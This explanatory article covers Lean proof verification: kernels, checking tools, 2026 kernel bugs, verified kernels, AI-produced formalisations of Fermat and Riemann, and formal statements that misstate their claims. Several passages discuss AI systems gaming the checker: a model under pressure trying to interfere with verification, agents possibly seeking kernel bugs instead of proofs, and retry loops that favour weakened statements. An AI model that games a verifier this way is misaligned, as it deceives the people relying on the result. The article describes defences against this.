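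### Statement, proof term and kernel

Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, introduces Lean with a theorem that 2 equals 2:

```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  sorry
```

The part between the colon and `:=` is the statement, and the part after `:=` is the proof. The word `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. It closes any goal, even that 2 equals 3, and Lean compiles the file with a warning. Replacing `sorry` with `rfl` gives a real proof here. `rfl` is short for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself.

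Here `rfl` is a tactic, an instruction to a program that constructs a proof. The program's output is a proof term, an expression that records the complete proof, in this case `Eq.refl 2`. In Lean's logic a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. The kernel therefore checks a proof by working out the type of the term and comparing it with the statement. A theorem from elementary logic shows how:

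```
theorem detach (P Q : Prop) (p : P) (h : P → Q) : Q := h p
```

Here `p` is a proof of $P$, and `h` is a proof that $P$ implies $Q$. Lean treats `h` as a function that turns any proof of $P$ into a proof of $Q$, and the term `h p` applies this function to `p`. The kernel confirms that `h` takes a proof of $P$, that `p` is one, and that the result is a proof of $Q$, as the theorem states. If `p` were a proof of some other statement, the types would not match and the kernel would reject the term. Applying `h` to `p` is the step in Hilbert's definition by which a line $A_i$ follows from $A_j$ and $A_j \Rightarrow A_i$. The kernel can also calculate. It accepts `rfl` as a proof of `2 + 2 = 4` because both sides evaluate to the same number.

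A proof term is a certificate, like the two factors of $2^{67}-1$. Tactics can be long and full of bugs, and a language model may have written them by trial and error. But at worst, a bad tactic should produce a term that the kernel rejects.

A term may also rest on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal in a quotient, as 1:00 and 13:00 are the same position on a clock face. `Classical.choice` supplies an element of any collection known to be non-empty. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates standard set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and translates such a type theory back into set theory with extra axioms for certain very large infinite sets.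 Anyone who trusts set theory with these extra axioms has good reason to trust Lean's logic too.

### Checks in rising order of strictness

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. The manual then sets out a series of checks, each of which adds to the protection of the ones before it:

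| Check | What it adds | What the user still has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compile the file | Finds errors, missing steps and any `sorry` in the theorem itself | All imported files |
| List the axioms | Finds a `sorry` in an earlier lemma, and any added axioms | That no code has bypassed the kernel |
| Replay the stored proofs (lean4checker) | Finds theorems that never went through the kernel | That nobody tampered with the stored files or the meaning of the statement |
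| Compare with a separate statement (Comparator) | Finds altered statements, definitions and notation | The separate statement, the isolation of the test, the kernel |
| Recheck with several kernels | Finds a fault in any one kernel | Lean's logic, and that the kernels share no fault |

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who has spent years formalising mathematics in Lean, breaks the claim that a proof has been checked into four questions. He asks whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the formal statement, and whether the proof is valid. About 45% of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code. Five weeks later, Buzzard wrote that for many of these, nobody had yet answered all four questions, though he had no reason to expect a failure.

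A Lean file can contain programs that run during compilation and could, in theory, delete the user's files. Buzzard therefore compiles AI-generated code in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the computer.

To list the axioms, the user adds the line `#print axioms two_eq_two` after the theorem. If the proof depends on a `sorry` anywhere, even in a lemma many files away, the list includes `sorryAx`. An invented axiom appears under its own name. A name containing `_native` means that the proof relies on a compiled program's result that the kernel did not recompute, so the user must also trust Lean's compiler. Anything beyond the three standard axioms needs an explanation, but the list can also change for harmless reasons. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line theorem for which Lean 4.35.0 lists two standard axioms and Lean 4.36.0 lists all three. The file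 was unchanged, but the newer release used a different library proof for one step.

Comparator needs two files. The person who wants a theorem proved writes the first, the challenge, which states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. The prover supplies the second, which contains the same statement and a proof. Comparator compiles the prover's file in a sandbox and exports the result as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it then compares the two statements and every definition they depend on, checks the axioms against a permitted list, and checks the proof with the kernel. The comparison matters because a file can change what a symbol or a word such as "prime" means before it states the theorem. The statement would still look right, and the kernel would accept a valid proof of it.

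The guarantee is weaker if a challenge asks for a definition as well as a proof. Lean's *Comparator* describes a challenge that asks for a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, where the expected answer is True or False. A solver can answer with the Riemann hypothesis itself and correctly prove that it is equivalent to itself. Someone has to look at the answer to notice that it doesn't show whether the hypothesis is true.

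### The kernel faults of summer 2026

A bug in the kernel is more serious than other bugs because it could let a user prove `False`, Lean's name for a statement that cannot have a proof. The user could then derive every other statement from that one proof.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance and free of `sorry`. The conjecture is that you always reach 1 if you start with a positive integer and keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number $N$ with $3N+1$. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of `False` and reported it to Lean's developers, who had a fix an hour later. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel omitted a check when handling a complicated kind of recursive definition. Lean's logic was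 sound, but the kernel did not fully implement it. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the fault, because Lean's front end performs the missing check before it passes a definition to the kernel.

Kumar's file also passed nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda made the check that the official kernel lacked, but the copy used was a week old and had an unrelated bug for which a fix was already available. The false proof needed both bugs. Kumar thinks this was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its developer had copied that part of the design.

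Lawrence Paulson, who first wrote the proof assistant Isabelle, questions in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) whether it is worth storing proof terms for other programs to recheck. Isabelle doesn't need them, because only its kernel, a small protected part of the program, can create a theorem. Paulson compares storing proofs to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, and knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that had got past a proof assistant's kernel.

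De Moura's postmortem, published two days after Paulson's post, gives some counterexamples. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to search the Lean kernel for further mistakes. The AI found several, and nanoda caught all of them. This is decent evidence that a second kernel helps, at least if users keep it up to date. Lean's developers added tests for the fault and repaired the other mistakes. Comparator's public website now runs nanoda by default, and the developers follow new versions of nanoda daily.

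The summer's bugs were discovered because AI models had become good at finding them. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, writes that in earlier years people had found very few bugs that affected the kernel's soundness. He also addresses the worry that an AI agent might look for a kernel bug instead of a proof, which he has not seen one do without an explicit request.

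The kernel also depends on the software around it. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) reported a fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use. The fault made a nonsensical proof appear to pass until the developers patched it.

### Kernels with a proof of their own

Rechecking a proof with many kernels makes a shared mistake unlikely but cannot exclude one. A stronger remedy is to prove that a kernel never accepts a false theorem. De Moura announced two such kernels, con-leche and con-ron, in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (October 15, 2026). Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under Breitner's close supervision.

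The proof builds a model that interprets each Lean expression as a set. If a term $e$ has type $t$, the set for $e$ must be an element of the set for $t$. The statement `False` corresponds to the empty set, so a proof of `False` would be an element of a set that has no elements. By the theorem, everything con-leche accepts has such a model, so con-leche can never accept a proof of `False`. The theorem also covers Lean's logic, since a contradiction in the rules con-leche implements would also give a proof of `False`.

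The theorem assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. The argument is also circular in one respect, because the official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche. A bug in the official kernel could in principle have let a faulty consistency proof through. Con-leche would then accept a false theorem only if it had a bug of its own and its consistency proof was wrong at the point that should have ruled out that bug.

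The theorem describes con-leche's source code, but a computer runs a compiled version, and the compiler or the runtime may have bugs. Breitner therefore had an AI translate con-leche into Rust and used the verification tool Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to share the same bug, so checking a proof with both kernels gives good protection against such errors. The user still has to trust the hardware, the program that exports the proof, and the statement.

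The verified kernel con-leche checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, and needs fewer instructions than the official kernel. However, one Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura writes that the current method of exporting a whole proof to external kernels does not scale that far.

### Fermat's Last Theorem: 13 million lines

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any $n > 2$. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to some 129 pages and took months to verify, and his first version, from 1993, contained an error (Bailey, 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*). On September 4, 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its internal models had formalised a complete proof in Lean in 11 days. For comparison, Hales estimates that the formal proof of the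 Kepler conjecture took about 20 person-years.

Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code. His own machine soon ran out of memory, and he told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that even on this machine, the 13.4 million lines took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. He also ran Comparator, and the proof passed.

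Part of the theorem came from earlier work. Every exponent above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime, and a solution for exponent $mk$ gives one for exponent $m$, because $a^{mk} = (a^k)^m$. So it is enough to prove the theorem for exponent 4, which Fermat did himself, and for odd primes. Anthropic's main argument works only for primes from 17 upwards. The smaller odd primes, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, are all regular, since the smallest irregular prime is 37, and other mathematicians had already formalised the theorem for regular primes.

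Buzzard says that mathematicians learn essentially nothing about Fermat's Last Theorem from the formalisation, because he was already 99.9% sure of the proof and most number theorists were 100% sure. The interesting result, for him, is that an AI system can now formalise thousands of pages of existing literature in under two weeks. He expects such systems to find incomplete arguments in newer parts of number theory, where he is less confident in the published work.

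### The Riemann hypothesis: 17 million lines

In the Fermat case, Lean confirmed an argument that experts had accepted for three decades. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, who had also announced the Jacobian counterexample, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. There was no earlier proof for it to follow, so everything depended on Lean's check.

The hypothesis concerns the points $s$ at which the Riemann zeta function $\zeta$ equals 0. Mathlib already had a formal version, which says that for every complex number $s$,

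$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \neq 1,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \ldots\} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac12.$$

Specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted this definition. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that Alpöge could not have adapted it to suit the proof.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT began checking the same day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the proof uses only the three standard axioms. To make sure that nobody had altered the library underneath, Sutherland compared the compiled Mathlib files with the official copies, byte by byte. The exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes. By 22:05 UTC the kernels had produced these results:

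| Program | Material checked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official Lean kernel | Each of the 175,187 compiled files | Accepted all |
| nanoda | The whole exported proof | Accepted, in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | The whole exported proof | Accepted, in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Each of the 175,187 compiled files | Accepted all, five of them after a rerun with a higher step limit |
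| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | The whole exported proof | No verdict |
| Official Lean kernel | The whole exported proof | Still running |

The two programs without a verdict were older versions that could not process one of the proof's definitions. Someone in a hurry could easily have misread this as a rejection, or left it out of the report because other programs had accepted the proof.

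On November 21 the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof are correct, and answered each of Buzzard's four questions. Dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same export file. Volunteers had written a separate file containing only the statement and importing only Mathlib, and two independent comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several third-party checkers had checked the exported proof. The export contains only data, so hostile code in the original files could not affect these checks.

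Claude found the proof with Alpöge, wrote con-leche, and ran the checks for Sutherland. It could conceivably have missed the same kind of error in all three tasks, but that would also have to coincide with errors in the official kernel and in nanoda, which a person wrote in another language, Rust. Nanoda also helps because it does not use Lean's runtime. Sutherland compiled the library with Lean 4.33.1, whose runtime still had the fault that Ilunga reported.

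A version of 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, followed on November 25. Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with computer checks (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). A shorter proof takes much less computing power to recheck and gives mathematicians a better chance of reading it.

### Proof search with the checker in the loop

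A search system can use Lean on unfinished proofs. A model writes part of a proof, Lean returns the errors and remaining goals, and the model revises it until Lean accepts the proof or the budget runs out. For an open problem, the model can usually submit a proof of either the conjecture or its negation, so it can still succeed if the conjecture is false.

In May 2026 Google DeepMind applied this method to open problems with a system called AlphaProof Nexus. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that the system solved 9 of 353 problems posed by Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. The system also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. According to Aarhus University, the mathematician Gergely Bérczi identified suitable problems for the system and validated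 its solutions.

AlphaProof Nexus keeps a collection of incomplete proofs, with `sorry` marking the gaps. Some models revise these sketches and try to fill the gaps, while others rank the sketches so that the search continues from the more promising ones. A separate system, AlphaProof, can try to fill individual gaps. Later experiments suggest that most of this setup is unnecessary. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, gave general-purpose models the same 492 conjectures with a few basic tools and a limit of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them (30%) at an average cost of $10 per success, about the same as AlphaProof Nexus. On a random subset of 100 conjectures with a limit of $200, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44. The models in Adamczewski's test were newer than the one in AlphaProof Nexus, so their results are not due to the simpler method alone.

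Most of these conjectures have probably had little attention from mathematicians. For 47% of them, the database entry on the underlying sequence lists no links or references. Success rates on other collections are lower. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (October 2026) also used a simple loop, tried 236 open targets from a collection of formalised research conjectures, and settled eight. The system disproved several more as written, because their formal statements did not express the intended conjecture.

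A model under pressure to produce an accepted proof may try to interfere with the check, which Adamczewski's set-up prevents by using separate, isolated environments. The model works in one, a clean copy of Lean compiles the proof in another, and the final check runs in a third. None has network access, and only the text of the proof leaves the model's environment. The final check used SafeVerify, an older tool with the same purpose as Comparator. When Adamczewski rechecked Claude Opus 4.8's submissions with Comparator, five of the 147 successes failed because of an unusual defect in the formal statements, while two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only for lack of computing resources passed, giving a corrected total of 144.

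Long searches are worthwhile because the kernel's false acceptance rate is so low. One accepted proof in Moalla and colleagues' experiments took 1,123 rounds of revision. Over that many wrong attempts, a judge model with a 1% false acceptance rate and independent errors would almost certainly accept at least one. With a sound kernel, extra attempts cost money but do not make an accepted proof less trustworthy. Checking also takes little time compared with running the language model. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public service that completes Lean files for researchers and runs Comparator before it returns a result. The service proved 670 of 672 problems from a benchmark of university competition mathematics. Across its evaluation, the language model accounted for 86% of the running time and Lean's checking for 9%.

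### Authority and understanding

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes theorems that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he argues that mathematicians learn by doubting. For example, someone who doubts that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points can try to picture a line that meets it in three, and will see why the claim is true when the attempt fails. A proof is in this sense a dialogue between a person who makes a claim and a sceptic who resists it. Lean automates the sceptic's part, so a reader who sees only that Lean accepted the proof misses the dialogue. On this view, Friedman does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

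The charge that this is an appeal to authority is the weaker part of the objection. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the check on the Riemann proof, whereas readers cannot repeat a referee's judgment. Sutherland published the files and the commands, and the fastest kernel needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and less than four minutes on 64 threads. Few people will do this, and fewer will audit the kernel's code, so most readers still have to trust others. But they are trusting a handful of small programs that are used for every theorem and that many people are trying to break. Traditional mathematics also requires trust. Buzzard points to papers that assume results "known to the experts", and looks forward to finding out what some important proofs in his field really assume.

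Friedman has a strong case on understanding. Two days after the Riemann proof was released, KIberblick observed that nobody had yet understood it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities ended their certification by saying they looked forward to work that would explain its ideas. Some of Lean's most committed users share the concern. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large formalisation effort but warn that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage.

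Formalising a proof can help people understand it if they take part in the work. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes using Lean to improve his own research papers. Mathematicians who worked with AlphaProof Nexus found even its failed attempts useful, because a formal sketch showed them which steps were still open. Buzzard still has work to do on Fermat's Last Theorem, because his research grant requires him to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write an interactive document in which people can explore the modern proof. He doubts that Anthropic will do that for him.

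## Whether the formal statement says what was claimed

The first of Buzzard's four questions is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. A kernel can't check this because its input doesn't include the informal statement. Using more kernels doesn't help, because they all receive the same formal statement.

### A false statement and a provable one

Buzzard's example, in the Xena post that sets out his questions, is equivalent to this:

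```
import Mathlib

def FermatClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The first line loads Mathlib. The second introduces `FermatClaim` as the name of a `Prop`, a statement that may be true or false. The file contains no proof and compiles without one. The last line is the statement that for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$, if $n$ is at least 3, then $a^n + b^n$ does not equal $c^n$.

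Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive integers, but Lean's natural numbers start at 0. Without a positivity condition, the formal statement is false, because $a = b = c = 0$ and $n = 3$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$. Requiring only $c$ to be positive would not fix it, since $0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3$. The statement must require both $a$ and $b$ to be positive, which makes $c$ positive in any solution.

The statement in this file is false, so nobody can use it to claim a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But someone could use it to claim a disproof, because the four numbers above prove the statement's negation. In the same way, Moalla and colleagues' system disproved some conjectures only "as written."

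A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a misleading version for even $n \ge 6$. The intended condition is $p + q = n$, where $p$ and $q$ are odd primes. Karazoupis in effect required $p + q - n = 0$ instead, which looks equivalent. But in Lean, subtracting one natural number from another must give a natural number, so $6 - 20$ is 0. The condition therefore holds whenever $p + q \le n$, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy it for every $n \ge 6$. Leaving out the requirements that $n$ is even and the primes are odd, which make no difference here, the theorem and its proof take three lines:

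```
theorem goldbach_variant (n : ℕ) (h : 6 ≤ n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q - n = 0 :=
  ⟨3, 3, Nat.prime_three, Nat.prime_three, by omega⟩
```

Karazoupis submitted his version to Comparator's public website, where it passed all six kernel checks. These results were correct, since the formal statement is true and the proof is valid. He then tested 999,998 even targets in exact arithmetic, and $3 + 3$ equalled the target only for 6.

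Karazoupis planted this error, but a search could also produce a similar one by accident. A weakened statement is usually easier to prove than the intended one, so if an AI system writes both the statement and the proof and retries until Lean accepts the result, weakened statements are more likely to be accepted.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

Buzzard also reports in his post how often the Lean code in OpenAI's October release falls short of the papers. He says around 45% of the 722 papers have some Lean code, which would be about 325 papers, but he also refers to 290 theorems with Lean code, which is only 40% of 722. He doesn't reconcile the two figures. Most likely, one counts papers and the other counts theorems. The papers cover only 372 problems, so two papers may well rely on the same formal theorem.

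The count also depends on the date. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on the day of the release, OpenAI promised to add formalisations as it obtained them. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%.

For about 38 of the 290 theorems (13%), the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard points out that OpenAI never claimed it did, and his impression is that the company published while some formalisations were still incomplete. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement but not the headline result. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician who posts under that name on the social network Mathstodon, believes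 that the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis also omits the main theorem.

In these cases an expert can see the mismatch by comparing the two statements. The other 252 theorems may contain subtler differences, such as a missing condition or an unusual definition. Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10 that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

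OpenAI has retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none had Lean code. This is weak evidence that formalisation catches such errors. About 55% of the papers in the release had no Lean code, so three papers chosen at random would all lack it with probability $0.55^3$, or about one in six. If the three papers shared one mistake, they are closer to one case than three. OpenAI did warn readers, in notes quoted by *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

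Lean code may also cover the main result but not everything in the papers. Six OpenAI papers dated December 4, 2026 concern the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure, which determines which curves and functions on it are smooth. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but readers still depend on the written argument for that claim.

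### How much there is to read

For some theorems, comparing the formal statement with the claim takes a few minutes. One paper in the October release proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above $7/8$. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Leech and colleagues note that this leaves little room for rigging.

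A long formal proof does not add to the work of checking the final statement. Anthropic reports that in the Fermat project, humans wrote only the one-line statement of the final theorem, while Claude agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's and proved them. If an intermediate statement means something other than its name suggests, the proof of the final theorem still holds, because the kernel has checked that the theorem follows from what the agents actually proved. The misleading statement would matter only to someone who wanted to reuse it.

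The work of checking a statement does grow with the number of definitions that Mathlib lacks. A finite group is simple if it cannot be split into smaller groups in a certain way, and the classification theorem lists every such group. The list has several infinite families and 26 "sporadic" groups that belong to none of them. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof. The theorem's statement is in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and the file containing it imports more than 250,000 lines from over 900 files. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that the statement depends on, including those of the sporadic groups. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

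Buzzard considers the proof by Axiom's system by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But a proof does not rule out a definition that is too broad. If the definition of one family included every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivially true.

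The problem is much worse for the Hodge conjecture. Someone has proposed a formal statement of it for Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean. At the time of Buzzard's post, the statement relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, which still lacked basic ingredients such as the cycle class map. Because the conjecture is unproved, its formal statement also lacks the indirect support that Axiom's proof gives to the classification, so someone has to read the definitions or find another way to test them.

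### The written proof and the formal proof

If the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper, a Lean proof shows that the theorem is true, but the proof printed in the paper may still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, build their argument on this difference. They distinguish two tasks, both called autoformalisation. In the first, the theorem is already stated in Lean, and an AI system uses the written proof as a guide to a formal one. It succeeds when Lean accepts the result. In the second, the system must translate a whole text, including every definition, statement and argument, without changing its meaning.

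A system can succeed at the first task without checking the written proof. The researchers show this with the polynomial $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$, which is never negative for $x \ge -1$. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of this fact, based on the factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The factorisation is wrong because the product is $-1$ at $x = 0$, while $p(0) = 1$. The model found the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted the proof. In another test, the model received a correct proof and returned a different one that was also correct. A system that revises its attempt until Lean accepts it does not have to preserve the original reasoning, and it cannot do so if that reasoning is wrong.

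Bastounis and colleagues found the same thing in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of a viscous fluid. OpenAI published a paper showing that smooth solutions can break down in finite time, together with a Lean proof. One lemma in the paper concerns a function $F$ on a two-dimensional torus, which is a square with opposite edges joined. An operator $N$ takes the derivative in a fixed direction, and the lemma bounds $N^{-1}F$, the solution $\varphi$ of $N\varphi = F$ with average 0:

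$$\text{Paper: } \lVert N^{-1}F \rVert_{C^m} \le C_m \lVert F \rVert_{C^{m+4}} \qquad \text{Lean: } \lVert N^{-1}F \rVert_{C^m} \le K_m \lVert F \rVert_{C^{m+5}}$$

The $C^m$ norm of a function is the largest absolute value reached by the function or any of its derivatives up to order $m$. The paper bounds $m$ derivatives of the solution using $m+4$ derivatives of $F$. The closest Lean theorem uses $m+5$, so it is weaker.

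The difference comes from how the two proofs add up waves. Write $F$ as a sum of waves with frequencies $k$. If $F$ has $m+4$ bounded derivatives, the amplitude at frequency $k$ is at most of order $(1+|k|)^{-(m+4)}$. Taking $m$ derivatives of the solution multiplies this bound by a factor of order $|k|^m$, and inverting $N$ multiplies it by another factor of order $1+|k|$, so the resulting bound is of order $(1+|k|)^{-3}$. In two dimensions, the number of frequencies of size about $r$ is proportional to $r$, so the total behaves like the sum of $r \cdot r^{-3} = r^{-2}$, which is finite. The Lean proof uses an auxiliary theorem that requires the exponent 4 instead of 3, so it needs $F$ to have one more bounded derivative.

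The paper's stronger bound is correct in this case, despite the mismatch. The calculation needs only the estimate for inverting $N$, which holds because the direction is $(\sqrt2 - 1, 1)$ and fractions approximate $\sqrt2$ poorly.

The second, more fundamental mismatch is in how the two proofs bound an integral involving the pressure, a step in showing that two solutions coincide. The paper bounds it by a quantity $B_R$, which measures the difference between the solutions inside a region of size $R$. The Lean bound also contains $A_R$, which measures how fast that difference varies in space. The paper relies on a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof instead uses a simpler fact about the same operators together with a Sobolev inequality, which introduces $A_R$. Bastounis and colleagues say the two bounds are hard to compare. They conclude that the Lean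 code does not guarantee that the written proof is correct, but they do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

OpenAI describes its repository *NavierStokesAndEuler* as containing formalisations of "the results presented in" the papers. That description allows for a different route to the same result, and it does not claim that the code checks the paper line by line. A reader who only wants to know whether solutions can break down can rely on the formal theorem, but one who wants to cite the pressure bound or learn the method from the paper needs to check the written argument as if there were no Lean code.

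The formal theorem still has to be read carefully, because the official description of the Navier–Stokes prize problem lists four statements, any one of which would settle it. Statements A and B say that solutions remain smooth when no outside force acts on the fluid. C and D say that a breakdown can occur, and they allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI proved C and D. This does not refute A or B, because the breakdown may depend on the force. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the million-dollar prize, but only through "a controversial loophole".

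### A theorem about ambiguity

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can carry out the second task, faithful translation, in every case. Their example is a textbook that lists polynomials $p_0, p_1, p_2, \ldots$ with whole-number coefficients. Once the author has picked some $e$, every natural number $n$ gives an equation

$$p_e(n, x_1, \ldots, x_k) = 0$$

with $k$ unknowns. The textbook defines $n_e$ as the smallest $n$ whose equation cannot be solved in natural numbers. It then sets $r_e = 1/(n_e + 1)$ and remarks that $(r_e + 1)^2 = r_e^2 + 2r_e + 1$. The algebra is trivial. But if every $n$ gives an equation with a solution, then $n_e$ does not exist and the remark is about nothing.

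For $k \ge 9$, no algorithm can decide for every $e$ whether $n_e$ exists, even with an oracle that correctly reports whether any given program halts on a given input. The proof extends the connection between equations and programs behind Matiyasevich's theorem. For any program, there is a polynomial whose equation has a solution at $n$ exactly when the program halts on input $n$. So $n_e$ exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. The oracle can settle each input separately, but if the program halts on all of them, the search for an exception never ends. With more elaborate definitions, the researchers obtain problems at any finite level of a standard hierarchy of difficulty.

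Lean can accept the identity even when $n_e$ does not exist. For example, the polynomial $x_1 + x_2 - n$ is 0 at $x_1 = n$, $x_2 = 0$ for every $n$, so it has no $n_e$. A natural Lean definition of $n_e$ uses `sInf`, which returns the smallest element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. Lean therefore takes $n_e$ to be 0 and $r_e$ to be 1, and accepts the identity.

The theorem rules out a translator that always gives the right answer, but this limit is not specific to AI, since human translators are no better placed to decide such cases. A translator can also avoid the question by adding the existence of $n_e$ as an explicit hypothesis or by declining to translate. Careful authors prove that an object exists before they use it. In practice, the behaviour of `sInf` is what matters, because a default value can turn a meaningless sentence into a theorem without warning.

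Meta's attempt at the second task is better evidence of how hard it is. In spring 2026 the company announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote the reaction on the Lean community's forum. According to Meta's paper, 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalised, but Jack McCarthy could not find one formalisation without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at algebraic geometry and concluded that the system had proved exactly what was already in Mathlib and failed on everything else. These comments concern individual books and are not an audit of all 26. But Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, mainly with other AI systems, and missed errors that people found quickly.

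### How to check a statement

The first step is to read the formal statement and every definition it uses that does not come from a trusted library. This takes fairly little training. Taylor estimates that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to later check with confidence that AI had formalised his research papers correctly. It helps to know that in Lean the natural numbers include 0, their subtraction stops at 0, and division by 0 gives 0. A statement that uses division or subtracts natural numbers should be checked again.

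The next check is to try the definitions on cases with known answers. A new definition of "prime" should include 2 and exclude 1 and 4. The smallest sporadic group, $M_{11}$, has 7,920 elements, so it should be possible to prove that number from a definition of the group. Extreme cases such as 0, the empty set and the group with one element are good tests because authors often exclude them without saying so. Trying 0 exposes the error in Buzzard's version of Fermat's theorem. For a theorem that something exists, another check is to look at what the proof produces. Karazoupis's proof produces 3 and 3 for the target 20.

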